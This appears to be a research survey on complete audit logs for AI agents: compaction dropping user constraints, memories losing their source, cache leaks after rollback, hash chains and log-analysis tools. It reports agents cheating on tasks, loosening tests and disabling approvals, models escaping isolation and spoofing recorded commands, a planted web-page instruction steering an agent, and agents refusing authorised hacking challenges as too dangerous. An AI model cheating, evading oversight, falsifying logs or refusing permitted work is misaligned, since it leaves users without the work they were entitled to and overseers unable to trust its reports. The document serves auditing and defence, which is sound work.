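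Early compaction hardly changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. But it lowered the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the task of reproducing papers.

The scores did not reflect the rules lost in summarising. In the program-rebuilding task, the first message told the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness had explicitly asked for constraints to be included. Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The models summarised at different rates, so part of the rise may reflect which models reached a thirtieth summary.

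Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the files on disk. After compaction, an agent can reread the code it has written and work out where it was, but a rule stated only in the conversation is not saved anywhere else. Sehgal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about cut tool results, which is that the loss does most harm when the agent cannot get the information another way.

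The agents that cheated began doing so before the first compaction, so losing the rules didn't explain why they cheated. The cheating might even have contributed to the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

The study also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The resulting summaries kept 81% of these instructions, or about 75% when a second model judged them. They lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

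Part of the gap between 17% and 81% arises because ConPACT's definition excludes descriptions of the thing to be built, which are the instructions that survive best. In the real sessions, a little under two thirds of the instructions that resemble side constraints survived. The rest of the gap probably comes from the real sessions' better models and more coherent conversations. The real sessions are the better guide for someone who uses a current commercial coding agent, but each covers only one compaction, and a long job can involve dozens.

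Harness makers can prevent much of this loss. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, keep a list of constraints, and attach that list to every summary. More than 90% of the constraints then survived. In a test with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, barely above chance, to between 93% and 96%.

Salle and colleagues tried saving the entire conversation to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. This did not raise any model's scores, and it appeared to lower GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers from 0.38 to about 0.24. An auditor would still want the file, even if it doesn't help the agent.

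### Hiding old results instead of summarising

A harness can also save space by replacing old tool results with a short placeholder and leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with summarising, using five model configurations on 500 real software bugs. Tool results took up about 84% of a typical turn, so hiding all but the ten most recent saved a lot of space.

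Hiding old results and summarising each roughly halved the cost in most configurations, and summarising had no consistent advantage over hiding. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the strongest model tested, the agent solved 53.4% of the tasks at $1.29 each when it kept everything, 54.8% at $0.61 with old results hidden, and 53.8% at $0.64 with summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on did worse when text was removed. It solved 40.4% with everything kept, 36.4% with old results hidden, and 31.4% with summaries.

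A rule that exempts the user's messages from removal protects the constraints in them. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, take the results above as a sign that constraints disappear because a model rewrites the text, not because the text gets shorter, but that doesn't follow. Both methods that Lindenbauer and colleagues compared left the user's original request untouched, so neither could have lost a constraint in it. In ConPACT, keeping only the last five turns involved no rewriting and still lost almost everything.

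Hiding results is easier to audit than summarising them, though these experiments didn't measure this. A placeholder marks where text is missing. If the harness has kept the full history and the rule for hiding results is known, an auditor can work out exactly what the model received at a given step. A summary is new text, and running the summariser again may produce a different one, so an auditor needs the summary that the model received.

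### Memories without a source

Consolidation turns past sessions into memories. A model reads the history, selects facts, preferences and rules that seem worth keeping, and writes them as short notes for later use. The notes may record a claim without recording who made it.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) gives the example of a memory that the user lives in Seattle. An agent may reasonably update the user's profile if the user said so, but it should check first if the claim came from someone else's report. Once either has been stored as the note "The user lives in Seattle", the agent can't tell which source it came from. Zhan and colleagues call this authority collapse, because the note appears to justify actions that its source did not.

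The study tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from widely used systems, with seven models each on 350 pairs of written histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a claim. In the other, the claim came only from a source that didn't justify acting on it. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of instructions and model.

That number counts every combination in which a collapse occurred at least once. The average rate was 17.8% of the unauthorised claims. It was this low mainly because the models left 74% of these claims out of memory. About two thirds of the claims they kept lost the necessary information about their source. The only combination without a collapse had kept none of the 350 claims.

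Zhan and colleagues tested how such notes affect later actions by giving agents a note without its source and a task that depended on it. The agents acted on the note in 50.3% of the cases where they should not have and 49.4% of the cases where they should, so without the source they barely distinguished between the two. Mentioning the source in the wording of the note reduced the unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. Attaching a separate, correct label that stated what the note could justify reduced them to 5.8%.

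In a complete test that started from the original histories, an agent took 59 unauthorised actions in 350 cases without labels and none with labels that a model assigned. It completed about 40% of the legitimate tasks either way. The test used one combination of models and a simple policy under which nothing from a tool could authorise an action, so products with more complicated policies may do less well.

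Investigators face the same gap. Someone who finds a memory in the log of a later session has its exact wording but may not know whether the user ever said it. To find out, they need the log of the session in which the model wrote the memory, and a link between the two logs.

### Sub-agents that hand back nothing

When an agent delegates a task, the parent normally sees only the sub-agent's report. The sub-agent starts with whatever the parent passes on, so if the parent leaves out a constraint, the sub-agent may never receive it.

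The 98 silent workers in Sehgal and colleagues' agent were allowed, but not required, to hand over their results, and the final phase treated their silence as "nothing found". Suppose the shop owner from the earlier example has an agent that assigns each day in September to a different sub-agent. The one checking the 14th runs out of steps and returns nothing. The parent receives 29 reports of no double charges and tells the owner that there were none in September. The parent's log accurately shows that no sub-agent reported a problem.

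About half of all the workers stopped at exactly their step limit, so many of the silent ones may simply not have finished. Sehgal and colleagues don't report how many of the silent workers were unfinished. Their repaired harness passes on a worker's results automatically instead of leaving that choice to the worker.

There is less research on delegation losses than on compaction. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which faults spread more as chains of agents grew longer, and in which simply retrying repeated the original error. They also cite a benchmark in which agents recovered worst when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code. Missing reports and shortened lists may also be hard for agents to handle, because they don't come with an error message either.

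### Deleted text that still has an effect

Many harnesses let a user or program reject a step and return to an earlier point in the conversation. The harness then deletes the rejected text and continues as if the step had never happened. If this rollback is incomplete, the model can have more information than an investigator might assume, whereas in the cases so far it has had less.

Deleting part of a conversation may not remove its influence on the model. As the model processes text, the server stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again on the next call. If an application deletes part of the conversation but keeps using the old cache, the model still uses results computed from the deleted part.

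Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, measured the consequences with seven open-weight models. An agent had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient, but an earlier, rejected step had named a different one. After the rollback, Zhang and Yang asked for the decision twice with identical text, once using the old cache and once using a cache rebuilt from the remaining conversation. Neither request contained the deleted name.

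The document went to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. In all 63 cases, the outcome with the old cache was the same as when the rejected text stayed in the conversation, so deleting the text without rebuilding the cache made no difference to the decision. The errors disappeared when neutral words of the same length replaced the wrong name in the old text, which rules out the cache's length as their cause.

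The average of 25 in 63 is a poor estimate of how often this would happen in practice, because the models differed so much. Two of them made the error in all nine of their cases, and three never did. The error also can occur only if the application keeps a session's cache after a rollback. Some popular server programs are unaffected because they reuse stored results only when those results match the text of the new request. Zhang and Yang don't know how commercial services handle this.

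It can also happen without careless programming. Zhang and Yang repeated the test with the official rollback function of LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. The function correctly removed the rejected step from the saved conversation in all 45 cases, but the agent still chose the wrong recipient in 25 of them. LangGraph's guarantees don't cover the server's cache, and the server received no signal that the conversation had changed. An instruction to distrust rejected content reduced the errors from 25 to 14.

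In such a case, the log could contain every word of the request but not the wrong recipient's name, and an investigator would naturally conclude that the model had made the name up. When the server carries something over from earlier calls, even an exact copy of the text sent to a model is an incomplete record of what influenced it.

Shah and Kathrotia note that when a rollback removes a step from the conversation, it doesn't reverse a change to a file or recall a message the agent has already sent. A log that follows the cleaned-up conversation would therefore omit actions the agent took.

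### Which losses a log can reveal

An ordinary log starts from what the harness delivered, so Sehgal and colleagues conclude that nobody can find an earlier loss in it, even with closer reading or a better analysis program. In their production example, the log would have contained a broken piece of JSON, a sign that something was missing, but not the 128 deleted records or even their number.

Compaction usually happens after the harness has received the text, so there is a better chance of detecting what it removed. Salle and colleagues could count the dropped instructions in real sessions because the transcripts contained both the users' messages and the summary that replaced them. That comparison is impossible if a harness overwrites its history with the summary. Similarly, a source missing after consolidation may be in another session's log, and a finding that a sub-agent didn't report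 may be in the sub-agent's log, provided that someone kept the log and can connect it to the run in question.

Shah and Kathrotia tested how well common types of log expose these faults. They simulated 240 runs and planted a fault in half of them, such as a constraint that disappeared during compaction, a memory that lost its source, or a rollback that left the server's cache in place. Logs of tool calls alone detected 16.7% of the faulty runs. Conventional tracing, which records the timing and type of each event, detected 23.3% but raised a false alarm in 35% of the fault-free runs.

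Their own system, which records what crosses each boundary, detected 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms. Since they designed both the faults and the records meant to catch them, that score doesn't show how well the system would perform on real failures. The low scores of the other two logs also depend on the choice of faults, but they are easy to explain, because neither log contained the fields needed to notice a dropped constraint or an old cache.

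## What a complete trajectory log contains

A reader can answer a question from a log only if the log contains the necessary fields. In the shop example, the log recorded neither the tool's full output nor the 60 payments that reached the model, so nobody could work out how the agent had missed the double charge. A complete log of an agent's run would contain the following.

| Field | Question it answers |
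|---|---|
| The exact request sent at each call | What text did the harness give the model at this step? |
| The model identifier, as requested and as the provider reported it | Which model answered? |
| Settings, such as reasoning effort | Could a different setting explain a different answer? |
| Harness version | Which code assembled the context and enforced the rules? |
| Tool definitions | What could the model ask for, and how did the harness describe it? |
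| Each tool result, before and after cutting | Did the evidence exist, and did it reach the model? |
| Memory reads and writes | Where did a remembered claim come from, and when did the model receive it? |
| The input and output of each compaction | What did the summary leave out? |
| Links between an agent and its sub-agents | Which agent did this, and what did it pass on? |
| Approvals | Did anyone authorise this exact action? |
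| Timestamps | Did the approval come before the action? |
| Changes to files and systems | What did the agent alter? |
| The grader's input, rubric and decision | Does the score describe what happened in the run? |

### Where a field can mislead

The logged request has to be a copy made at the moment of sending. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is an evaluation harness, software that runs an agent on test tasks and grades it. Until a fix in October 2026, listed in UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), Inspect's logged inputs could change when an agent later edited a message in its history. An edit at step 40 could alter the logged input for step 4, and a reader might conclude that the model never received a passage that it did receive.

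The log needs to identify both the model the harness requested and the model that answered, because they aren't always the same. Hagar records both in TRACE because a provider may change the model behind a name. A different model can also answer just one request. Inspect's cost tracking now accounts for fallback models that take over after a refusal and routing services that pass requests to other models.

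The log should record settings as the harness sent them, because a harness can fail to apply what the user configured. Before version 0.3.278, Inspect ignored some tool settings for recent Claude models, including the one that forbids tool calls, if the user had also set a reasoning effort. Version 0.3.278 also changed the order in which some prompts combined text and images, and UK AISI warned that baseline scores might shift as a result. Someone comparing scores from before and after that release would need the harness version to explain a difference.

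Tool definitions can change too. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) mentions the "rug pull" attack, in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but remains trusted. A log that stored the definition only at installation would show the harmless version.

An approval is weak evidence unless the log links it to the action that followed. Inspect's approval entries record the proposed tool call, the approver's name, the decision and an explanation. But because of another fault, which UK AISI fixed in October 2026, the approval step could receive arguments that differed from the ones the tool ran with. A log that stores the approved call and the executed call separately would reveal such a mismatch.

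Shah and Kathrotia also propose counting how often the harness has used each approval. When an agent retries a step or resumes after a crash, it can carry out the same approved action again. If the shop owner approves one refund and the harness crashes after sending it but before recording it, the customer may be refunded twice. Both refunds would be linked to a genuine approval, and only the count would show that the second was unauthorised.

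A complete log includes timestamps, which collections of agent logs often lack. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment that ran existing logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without them, the program could only flag types of action that are generally risky, and it raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs.

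A complete log includes an identifier as well as the text for each memory, summary and sub-agent report, so that a reader can find the log that produced it. TRACE records which memories the harness selected, how it worded them, where it inserted them and whether anything changed them. An agent's log and its sub-agent's log also each need the other's run identifier and the step at which the handover took place.

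The grader needs its own entry in the log because it can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging what the grader received, the rubric it applied and the decision it made, since judge models vary from run to run and simple matching rules can reject good answers. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, the scoring program was faulty, and the agent's trajectory would not have shown it.

### What existing designs record

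Logs from Inspect contain most of these fields, though not always in full. According to UK AISI's developer reference page *inspect_ai.event*, the entry for each model call includes the messages, the available tools, the settings, the output and the number of retries. It also records whether Inspect reused a stored reply instead of running the model.

The messages in that entry are in Inspect's own format, which it translates for each provider. Only the raw request shows whether the translation went wrong, as it did with the ignored tool settings. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect by default keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, though evaluators can switch on an option to keep them all. For most major providers, Inspect keeps the provider's identifier for every request, so an evaluator can at least ask the provider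 about a particular call.

When Inspect shortens a tool result, the log entry records the result's size in bytes before and after. From those sizes, the shop's developer could have seen that most of the payments were missing, but not what was in them. Entries for commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's code, hold at most 100 lines of output. If the payments tool printed one payment per line, such an entry would hold a third of the payments.

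TRACE keeps more of the request. Before every call, it saves the complete context the harness assembled and the request as the harness sends it. It also saves all tool definitions, tool calls and changes to files in the agent's workspace. It hides the logging code from the agent. This level of detail suits a researcher who runs short sessions on a harness they control. Like any customer-side logger, TRACE cannot record what the provider adds after the request arrives.

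Companies that run agents as products are more likely to use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation such as a database query or a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines how to name and structure the fields for model calls, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for agents.

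OpenTelemetry's conventions don't call for recording message text by default. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, describes the event that carries chat history, inputs and outputs as opt-in, and adds that some programming languages don't support it yet. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that a developer can connect an application to OpenTelemetry with one line of code but must enable the capture of prompts and replies separately. An older version of the conventions explained that message text is left out partly because contexts can be extremely large and sending them to a monitoring system can slow the application down. OpenTelemetry also called the content "potentially sensitive".

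These defaults are reasonable for monitoring a busy service but inadequate for an investigation. A company can follow the standard, collect logs for a year, and discover after an incident that it has the time of every call but none of the text.

The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development" and tells makers of existing logging software to keep producing the older version of the fields unless a user asks for the newest. Two products can therefore follow the conventions and still produce different logs.

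Gertler and colleagues address a different gap, which is that nobody can say exactly which harness was running. They divide the harness into eight parts:

- orchestration and planning;
- context and memory;
- the interfaces to tools;
- operational knowledge, meaning standing instructions and procedures;
- sandboxing;
- permissions;
- verification, evaluation and observability;
- the runtime, which handles matters such as retries and time limits.

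A complete trajectory log records parts of the system separately when they can fail separately. An agent inside a sealed sandbox can still delete the user's project if its permissions allow it, and strict permissions can't contain a program that has escaped its sandbox. A single "security" entry would not show which protection had failed.

The proposal calls for five records: what the maker released, which parts may change, the configuration when a run began, every material change during the run, and the configuration and outcome at the end. Changes during a run matter because some agents can edit their own harness. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that loosens a test so that incomplete work passes, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. Each edit might look minor on its own. In their example entry, based on Claude Code's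 public documentation, they note that the product doesn't produce any of the three run-level records in the proposed form, although its session logs and permission events allow a partial reconstruction.

This description doesn't have to include every output or tool call, so it can't replace a trajectory log. It would show that the harness limited tool results to 6,000 characters, but not that the limit removed payment 211.

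| | Inspect | TRACE | OpenTelemetry conventions | Gertler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Testing agents | Experiments on parts of a harness | Monitoring software in use | Stating which harness ran |
| The model's input | Messages for every call; by default, raw requests for the first few calls and for errors | Full context and request for every call | Only if someone switches it on | Not required |
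| Tool results | Result, with byte counts if Inspect cut it | As part of each recorded context | Only if someone switches it on | Not required |
| Also records | Approvals, scores, later corrections to scores | Each memory's path into the context; file changes | Times, component roles, tool-call identifiers | Permissions, sandbox limits, and changes to them during a run |

### A record at every transfer

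Shah and Kathrotia organise their log around transfers of text and other state, because that is where information gets lost or gains false authority. They identify eight transfers: reading a tool result, assembling the context, compacting it, writing a memory, consolidating memories, acting on the outside world, rolling back, and delegating to a sub-agent. Each has an audit point, which specifies what the harness must record at that moment and what someone can check using that record.

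All eight records share one format, with six parts:

1. The type of transfer, the step, the session, the time, and a link to the previous record.
2. Who or what acted, on whose behalf, and under which approval.
3. Identifiers, hashes and source labels for the pieces of text that went in.
4. The same for the pieces that came out, with pointers to the full text.
5. The checks the harness ran, their results, and the user's constraints in force at the time.
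6. For actions and rollbacks, identifiers that tie the saved state of files, conversation and memory to the cache on the model's server.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. An auditor can use a hash to check whether a stored text is the original, but can't recover the text from it. So the full text has to be stored elsewhere, in what Shah and Kathrotia call the backing store.

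An auditor can trace an action back to its origin by matching the outputs of one record to the inputs of another. Shah and Kathrotia give a hypothetical example in which an agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction. The page is so long that it triggers compaction, and the summary drops one of the user's constraints. The agent then saves some of the page to memory. In a later session, it retrieves that memory and does something the user had forbidden. An auditor can use the records to trace the forbidden action to the memory and then to the web page, and a separate record shows that compaction dropped the constraint. This is possible only if the first session's text is kept for as long as the memory exists.

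Source labels record how far the harness should trust a piece of text and how sensitive that text is. The harness has to attach them itself, because text can contain false claims about its origin. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line made a simple source check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by tying each tool result to the call that requested it and ignoring any statement about sources inside the result.

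Trust labels are harder to maintain when a model summarises earlier text. Giving the summary the lowest trust level among its inputs means one web page can make a whole conversation untrusted, while giving it the highest means text from that page is trusted as much as the user's messages. Harnesses can avoid the problem by summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or by hiding old tool results instead of rewriting them.

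Ordinary code can do most of the checking, such as comparing hashes or confirming that an order number is still present after compaction. Deciding whether a summary still contains a paraphrased constraint requires an extra model call, and an attacker may be able to mislead the checking model with the same text that misled the agent.

The records themselves take little space and little time to produce. Shah and Kathrotia measured 20,000 operations with their own software, and the records averaged 524 bytes. The median time to produce a record was about 12 to 22 microseconds for seven of the eight types and 82 microseconds for the eighth, compaction. A run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte of records, not counting the full text in the backing store. Agents that work from screenshots need far more storage, because a changing screen can't be fetched again and so the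 images have to be archived. For a run of that length, the images take hundreds of megabytes or more.

The harness writes these records because the model's own account of what it read or did may be wrong. They go into a store that the agent can't alter. Many coding agents can edit any file their user can, so keeping the log in an ordinary folder on the same machine doesn't protect it.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

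People with access to a log may also want to change it, sometimes for good reasons. Inspect lets evaluators correct a score after a run, and its editing functions keep the original value, the editor's name and the reason. This history helps prevent accidental confusion, but it doesn't stop someone from rewriting the file by other means. UK AISI warns users about logs from strangers: "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it".

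A hash chain makes such rewriting detectable. Each record includes the previous record's hash, and its own hash covers both its content and that earlier hash. The shop agent's log might contain these three records, with invented four-character hashes instead of the 64-character ones produced by SHA-256, a common hash function.

| Record | Content | Previous record's hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
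| 1 | The payments tool returned 300 records | none | 4a1f |
| 2 | The harness passed 60 records to the model | 4a1f | b72c |
| 3 | The agent reported no double charges | b72c | 90de |

Suppose the company that sells the agent wants to hide the fault and changes "60" to "300" in record 2. An auditor who recomputes that record's hash gets e35b, but record 3 still contains the original hash, b72c. The auditor therefore knows someone altered record 2 after the harness wrote record 3. The mismatch doesn't reveal the original number or who changed it.

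A more careful forger would put e35b into record 3 and recompute that record's hash as well. The three records would then be consistent with each other, but the last hash would no longer be 90de. Catching this requires a copy of 90de kept where the forger can't reach it. The copy is also needed to catch a forger who deletes record 3, because the two remaining records still form a valid chain. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system called the Agent Flight Recorder that can publish such hashes on a public ledger. Their design assumes that the operator doesn't rewrite the store, but an investigator looking into the operator's conduct can't assume that.

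A hash chain can't reveal an event that the harness never logged. If the agent refunded a customer through a route that the harness doesn't record, the chain would be intact but the refund would be missing from the log. UK AISI's October 2026 updates included fixes for two such gaps. One let an agent's commands bypass the transcript, and the other caused Inspect to drop events while a different task was suppressing its own events.

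A hash chain also can't reveal that a record was false from the start. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal security tests. The agents had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the ones that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some spoofing, all of it small in scale. The investigators also saw attempts to alter earlier entries but didn't establish that any had succeeded. A hash chain would have protected those earlier entries, but it would also have preserved the spoofed ones.

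Finding a missing or false record requires a second source that the agent doesn't control. For the shop, this could be the payment company's list of refunds. Gertler and colleagues propose that harnesses record each change at the point where it takes effect, regularly compare the log with separate observations of the system's state, and declare which parts of the system they can't observe.

### Storing every request without storing it all

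Keeping the exact request for every call sounds expensive because each request normally repeats everything before it. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens. The first request has 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the hundredth 200,000. Storing every request in full takes

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens.

Storing only what each call added takes 2,000 × 100 = 200,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of what storing every full request takes. The gap widens as the run gets longer. Doubling the number of calls to 200 doubles the additions to 400,000 tokens but roughly quadruples the full requests to 40.2 million.

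A log can be made smaller without losing information by storing each piece of text once, under an identifier, and keeping an ordered list of identifiers for each call. To rebuild the request for call 37, a program looks up the pieces on that call's list and joins them. The list should include the tool definitions and settings, which take up little space because they rarely change. If the harness also stored a hash of the request when sending it, the program can confirm that the rebuilt version is identical to the original, including its formatting.

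Compaction breaks the pattern because the next request no longer starts with the previous one. Suppose that after call 50 the harness replaces the conversation with its standing instructions and a summary, 10,000 tokens in all. Call 51 adds 2,000 new tokens, so its request has 12,000. A program that kept joining the logged pieces would produce 102,000 tokens of text that the model never received in that form. The log therefore needs a snapshot of the context at this point, which later calls can build on. The snapshot raises the total from 200,000 to 210,000 tokens.

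The log must also keep the text from before the compaction, so that someone can compare it with the summary. When a harness hides old tool results, the log needs only a new list with placeholders in the right positions.

Since version 0.3.206, Inspect's log format has stored repeated messages once and compressed files more tightly. UK AISI reports that logs from typical agent benchmarks shrank to about a tenth of their previous size, and that logs from longer tasks shrank much more. This weakens the argument that storage costs alone rule out complete logs, at least for text.

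Some designs store the full text of model calls separately from the index. NVIDIA documents a system for collecting agent runs in which the main record lists the model calls and a separate store holds the raw requests and responses. This makes the record quick to search, but its pointers are useful only if the text they lead to is still there. NVIDIA's collector clears an attempt's stored calls before retrying it, even if the earlier try was killed partway. This keeps the two tries from getting mixed up, but anyone who wants to know why the first one failed needs to have saved its text before the retry.

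### Inspection, replay and exact reproduction

An inspectable log lets a person read what the model received, what it produced and what the harness did in response. It must contain all the text, but it doesn't require working software. The shop owner could learn from it that the agent received only 60 of the 300 payments, but not whether the agent would have spotted the double charge if it had received them all.

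Running an agent again with one thing changed requires a log that permits replay. In a replay, the harness runs as before, but a program answers each tool call with the recorded result instead of calling the real tool, so the agent doesn't send an email or issue a refund a second time. Replay needs the original harness version, its configuration, and each tool result matched to the exact call that produced it.

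Replay becomes difficult when the agent departs from its original path. If the shop agent now asks for the payments sorted by customer, the log has no result to return. The investigator can end the replay there, call the real tool and accept that its data may have changed, or invent a result. Hagar avoided this problem by fixing the search results in advance, but an investigator of a real incident has only the results the agent requested.

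TRACE can also hold the model's replies fixed by feeding the harness prepared ones, so that an entire run takes place offline. Using the replies from a real run, a developer could check whether a new harness version handles them correctly, without paying for model calls or having the model's randomness affect the result. The developer could not use this test to learn how the model would have responded to a different context.

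Repeating a run's setup is a weaker test than replay. Inspect can export the configuration stored in a log for use in another run. The new run calls the model again and may get different answers, although the documentation describes this as a way to "reproduce the run".

Exact reproduction means getting the same output, token for token. A model normally picks each token at random from several likely candidates, so reproducing its choices requires the same input and the same random numbers. It also requires the same model weights, and software and hardware that do the arithmetic in the same order, because a tiny rounding difference can change which of two close candidates is picked. One changed token becomes part of the context for everything that follows. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can in principle control all of this, with some effort.

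Customers of a hosted model control very little of it. The provider can retire the model or update it without changing its name. Its servers usually process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can affect rounding even when the customer has turned off random sampling. The provider may also add instructions, withhold the model's full reasoning, or reuse a cache that the customer can't inspect. If the customer can't inspect the cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the harness should at least log its state as unknown.

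Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that reproducing a failure requires controlling, replaying or at least logging the random elements of a run, and that current testing frameworks offer limited support for this. When a failure doesn't recur, developers may not be able to tell whether it came from a real defect, an unlucky random choice or a temporary problem in the agent's environment.

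An agent that deletes a customer's files in one run out of ten will complete five replays without deleting any 59% of the time, so five clean replays after a deletion don't show that the log is wrong or that the fault is gone. Investigators who use a hosted model therefore have to replay a step many times and compare how often the failure occurs with and without the suspected cause. They depend on output saved at the time to know what the model did in the original run.

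## Reading logs too long for people to read

Even a complete log can go unread because of its length. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analysed a run in which an agent had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls, launched sub-agents 79 times and went through eight compactions, while a human operator sent 57 messages, mostly to sort out practical problems. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take one person about 650 hours to read, at three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

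Reading only the main agent's output would take about 70 hours and would miss the 89% of tokens that the sub-agents produced. Someone who reads only the finished paper may miss invented references, fabricated data or a basic misunderstanding if the paper is well written. Evaluators therefore use software to find the parts of a log worth reading.

### From raw log to report

Transect is an open-source program from UK AISI and Meridian Labs, which develops log-analysis tools. The user first writes a "Spec", a reusable file that defines the activities to look for in one type of evaluation, such as debugging or writing up, and gives background on the task. Transect then works in five stages:

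1. Ingest: Transect converts the log to a common format and numbers the model's outputs, which gives every event a place on one timeline. The timeline shows order, not elapsed time.
2. Select: The user chooses a task and one or more attempts at it. By default, Transect picks the earliest successful attempt if there is one, so anyone investigating failures has to change that setting.
3. Scan: Programs called scanners search the log for events or kinds of behaviour.
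4. Store: Transect saves the results in tables, together with a record of which judge model gave which answer.
5. Render: Transect produces a report that shows activities, token use, sub-agents and compactions on the timeline, with links from each label to the passage it describes.

Structural scanners extract information that the log records explicitly, such as compactions, operator messages and token counts. They don't call a language model, so they are cheap to run and repeatable. Judged scanners use a judge model to interpret what happened, for example whether the agent was designing an experiment or interpreting a result. They can find behaviour that isn't recorded in any log field, but they can be wrong.

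A judge model, like an agent, works only from the text it receives. Transect's built-in activity scanner normally gives the judge at most 300 characters of each message and of each piece of reasoning. Its built-in sub-agent scanner labels a sub-agent by the main agent's instructions, so a sub-agent asked for a literature survey gets the literature label even if it spends its time debugging. For the research run, Pilditch and colleagues wrote their own activity scanners, which gave the judge the full text of each output and up to three outputs on either side.

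### What the research run looked like

The agent and the judge both ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The judge labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and Transect kept the most common label. Only two outputs were labelled "Hypothesising", compared with 56 labelled "Reflecting" and 27 labelled "Evidence interpretation". In both "Hypothesising" outputs, the main agent was planning theoretical results for a method it had already proposed.

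Token use showed a similar pattern. The run used 14.5 million tokens, counting both new input and output. Reviewing the manuscript took 7.8 million and writing it took 2.9 million, together about three quarters of the total. Developing ideas for a solution took about 22,000, or 0.15%. The people who ran the original evaluation had also noticed that their agents wrote up negative findings thoroughly but had few new ideas.

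The low count of hypotheses is weaker evidence than it looks. Each output counted under only one label, so a hypothesis in the middle of a long debugging message would not have counted. The judge's five labels all agreed for 82% of outputs, so the model was fairly consistent, but the labels could still be wrong. Pilditch and colleagues had no human labels to check them against.

An automatic search of three registries checked the manuscript's references without relying on a judge. Of the 46 works the agent cited, the search confirmed 20, found a matching title for another 8, and left 18 unconfirmed. In an unpublished paper by human researchers on the same problem, it left 4 of 69 unconfirmed. An unconfirmed reference isn't necessarily invented, but a reviewer can look up these 18 instead of reading 13 million tokens.

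A structural scanner also found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, two thirds of them in the manuscript folder. The analysis could not assign a purpose to 558 of these cases. Even when the purpose is clear, as when a sub-agent opens a review of the draft, the record doesn't show whether the sub-agent acted on the review.

Pilditch and colleagues could not establish why the run went this way. The agent may tend to write rather than generate ideas, the harness may support scientific work poorly, or some of the reasoning may be missing from the log. The timing of the operator's messages doesn't show whether they changed what the agent did. A new activity began within three steps of 18 of the 57 messages, but the operator may have been responding to a change already under way. Evaluators could test an explanation by changing the setup and repeating the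 run several times. For example, they could make the agent compare several ideas before it starts writing. Pilditch and colleagues studied one attempt at one task, and they don't claim to have measured the agent's research ability.

### Choosing a tool and testing a scanner

Transect builds on Inspect Scout, an open-source library that organises logs into a searchable database, runs scanners on them, and compares the results with human labels. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs built Scout together, and NIST, the US standards institute, advised on its features. Scout's users write their own scanners and combine the results themselves. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets users explore a collection of logs interactively with help from a language model.

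Docent seems better suited to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, and Transect to someone who wants to apply the same categories to many runs. Pilditch and colleagues compare only the tools' designs and did not test whether reviewers find more, or work faster, with Transect.

With any tool, an analyst has to turn a vague question into a working scanner. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in Scout with agents that scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking challenges.

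| Step | What they did in the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Set out to check whether something had made the scores invalid |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Removed incomplete runs and put the rest into a common format |
| 3. Explore the logs | Read low-scoring runs and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous" |
| 4. Refine the question | Asked specifically about refusals |
| 5. Develop a scanner | Had a judge model sort runs into no refusal, partial, indirect or critical refusal |
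| 6. Validate the scanner | Compared the judge's labels with a researcher's |
| 7. Use the results | Counted refusals by model, which also showed which tasks to run again |

While exploring, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which missed refusals worded differently. At first, their judge sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge instead of grading it, until they made the context explicit in its prompt.

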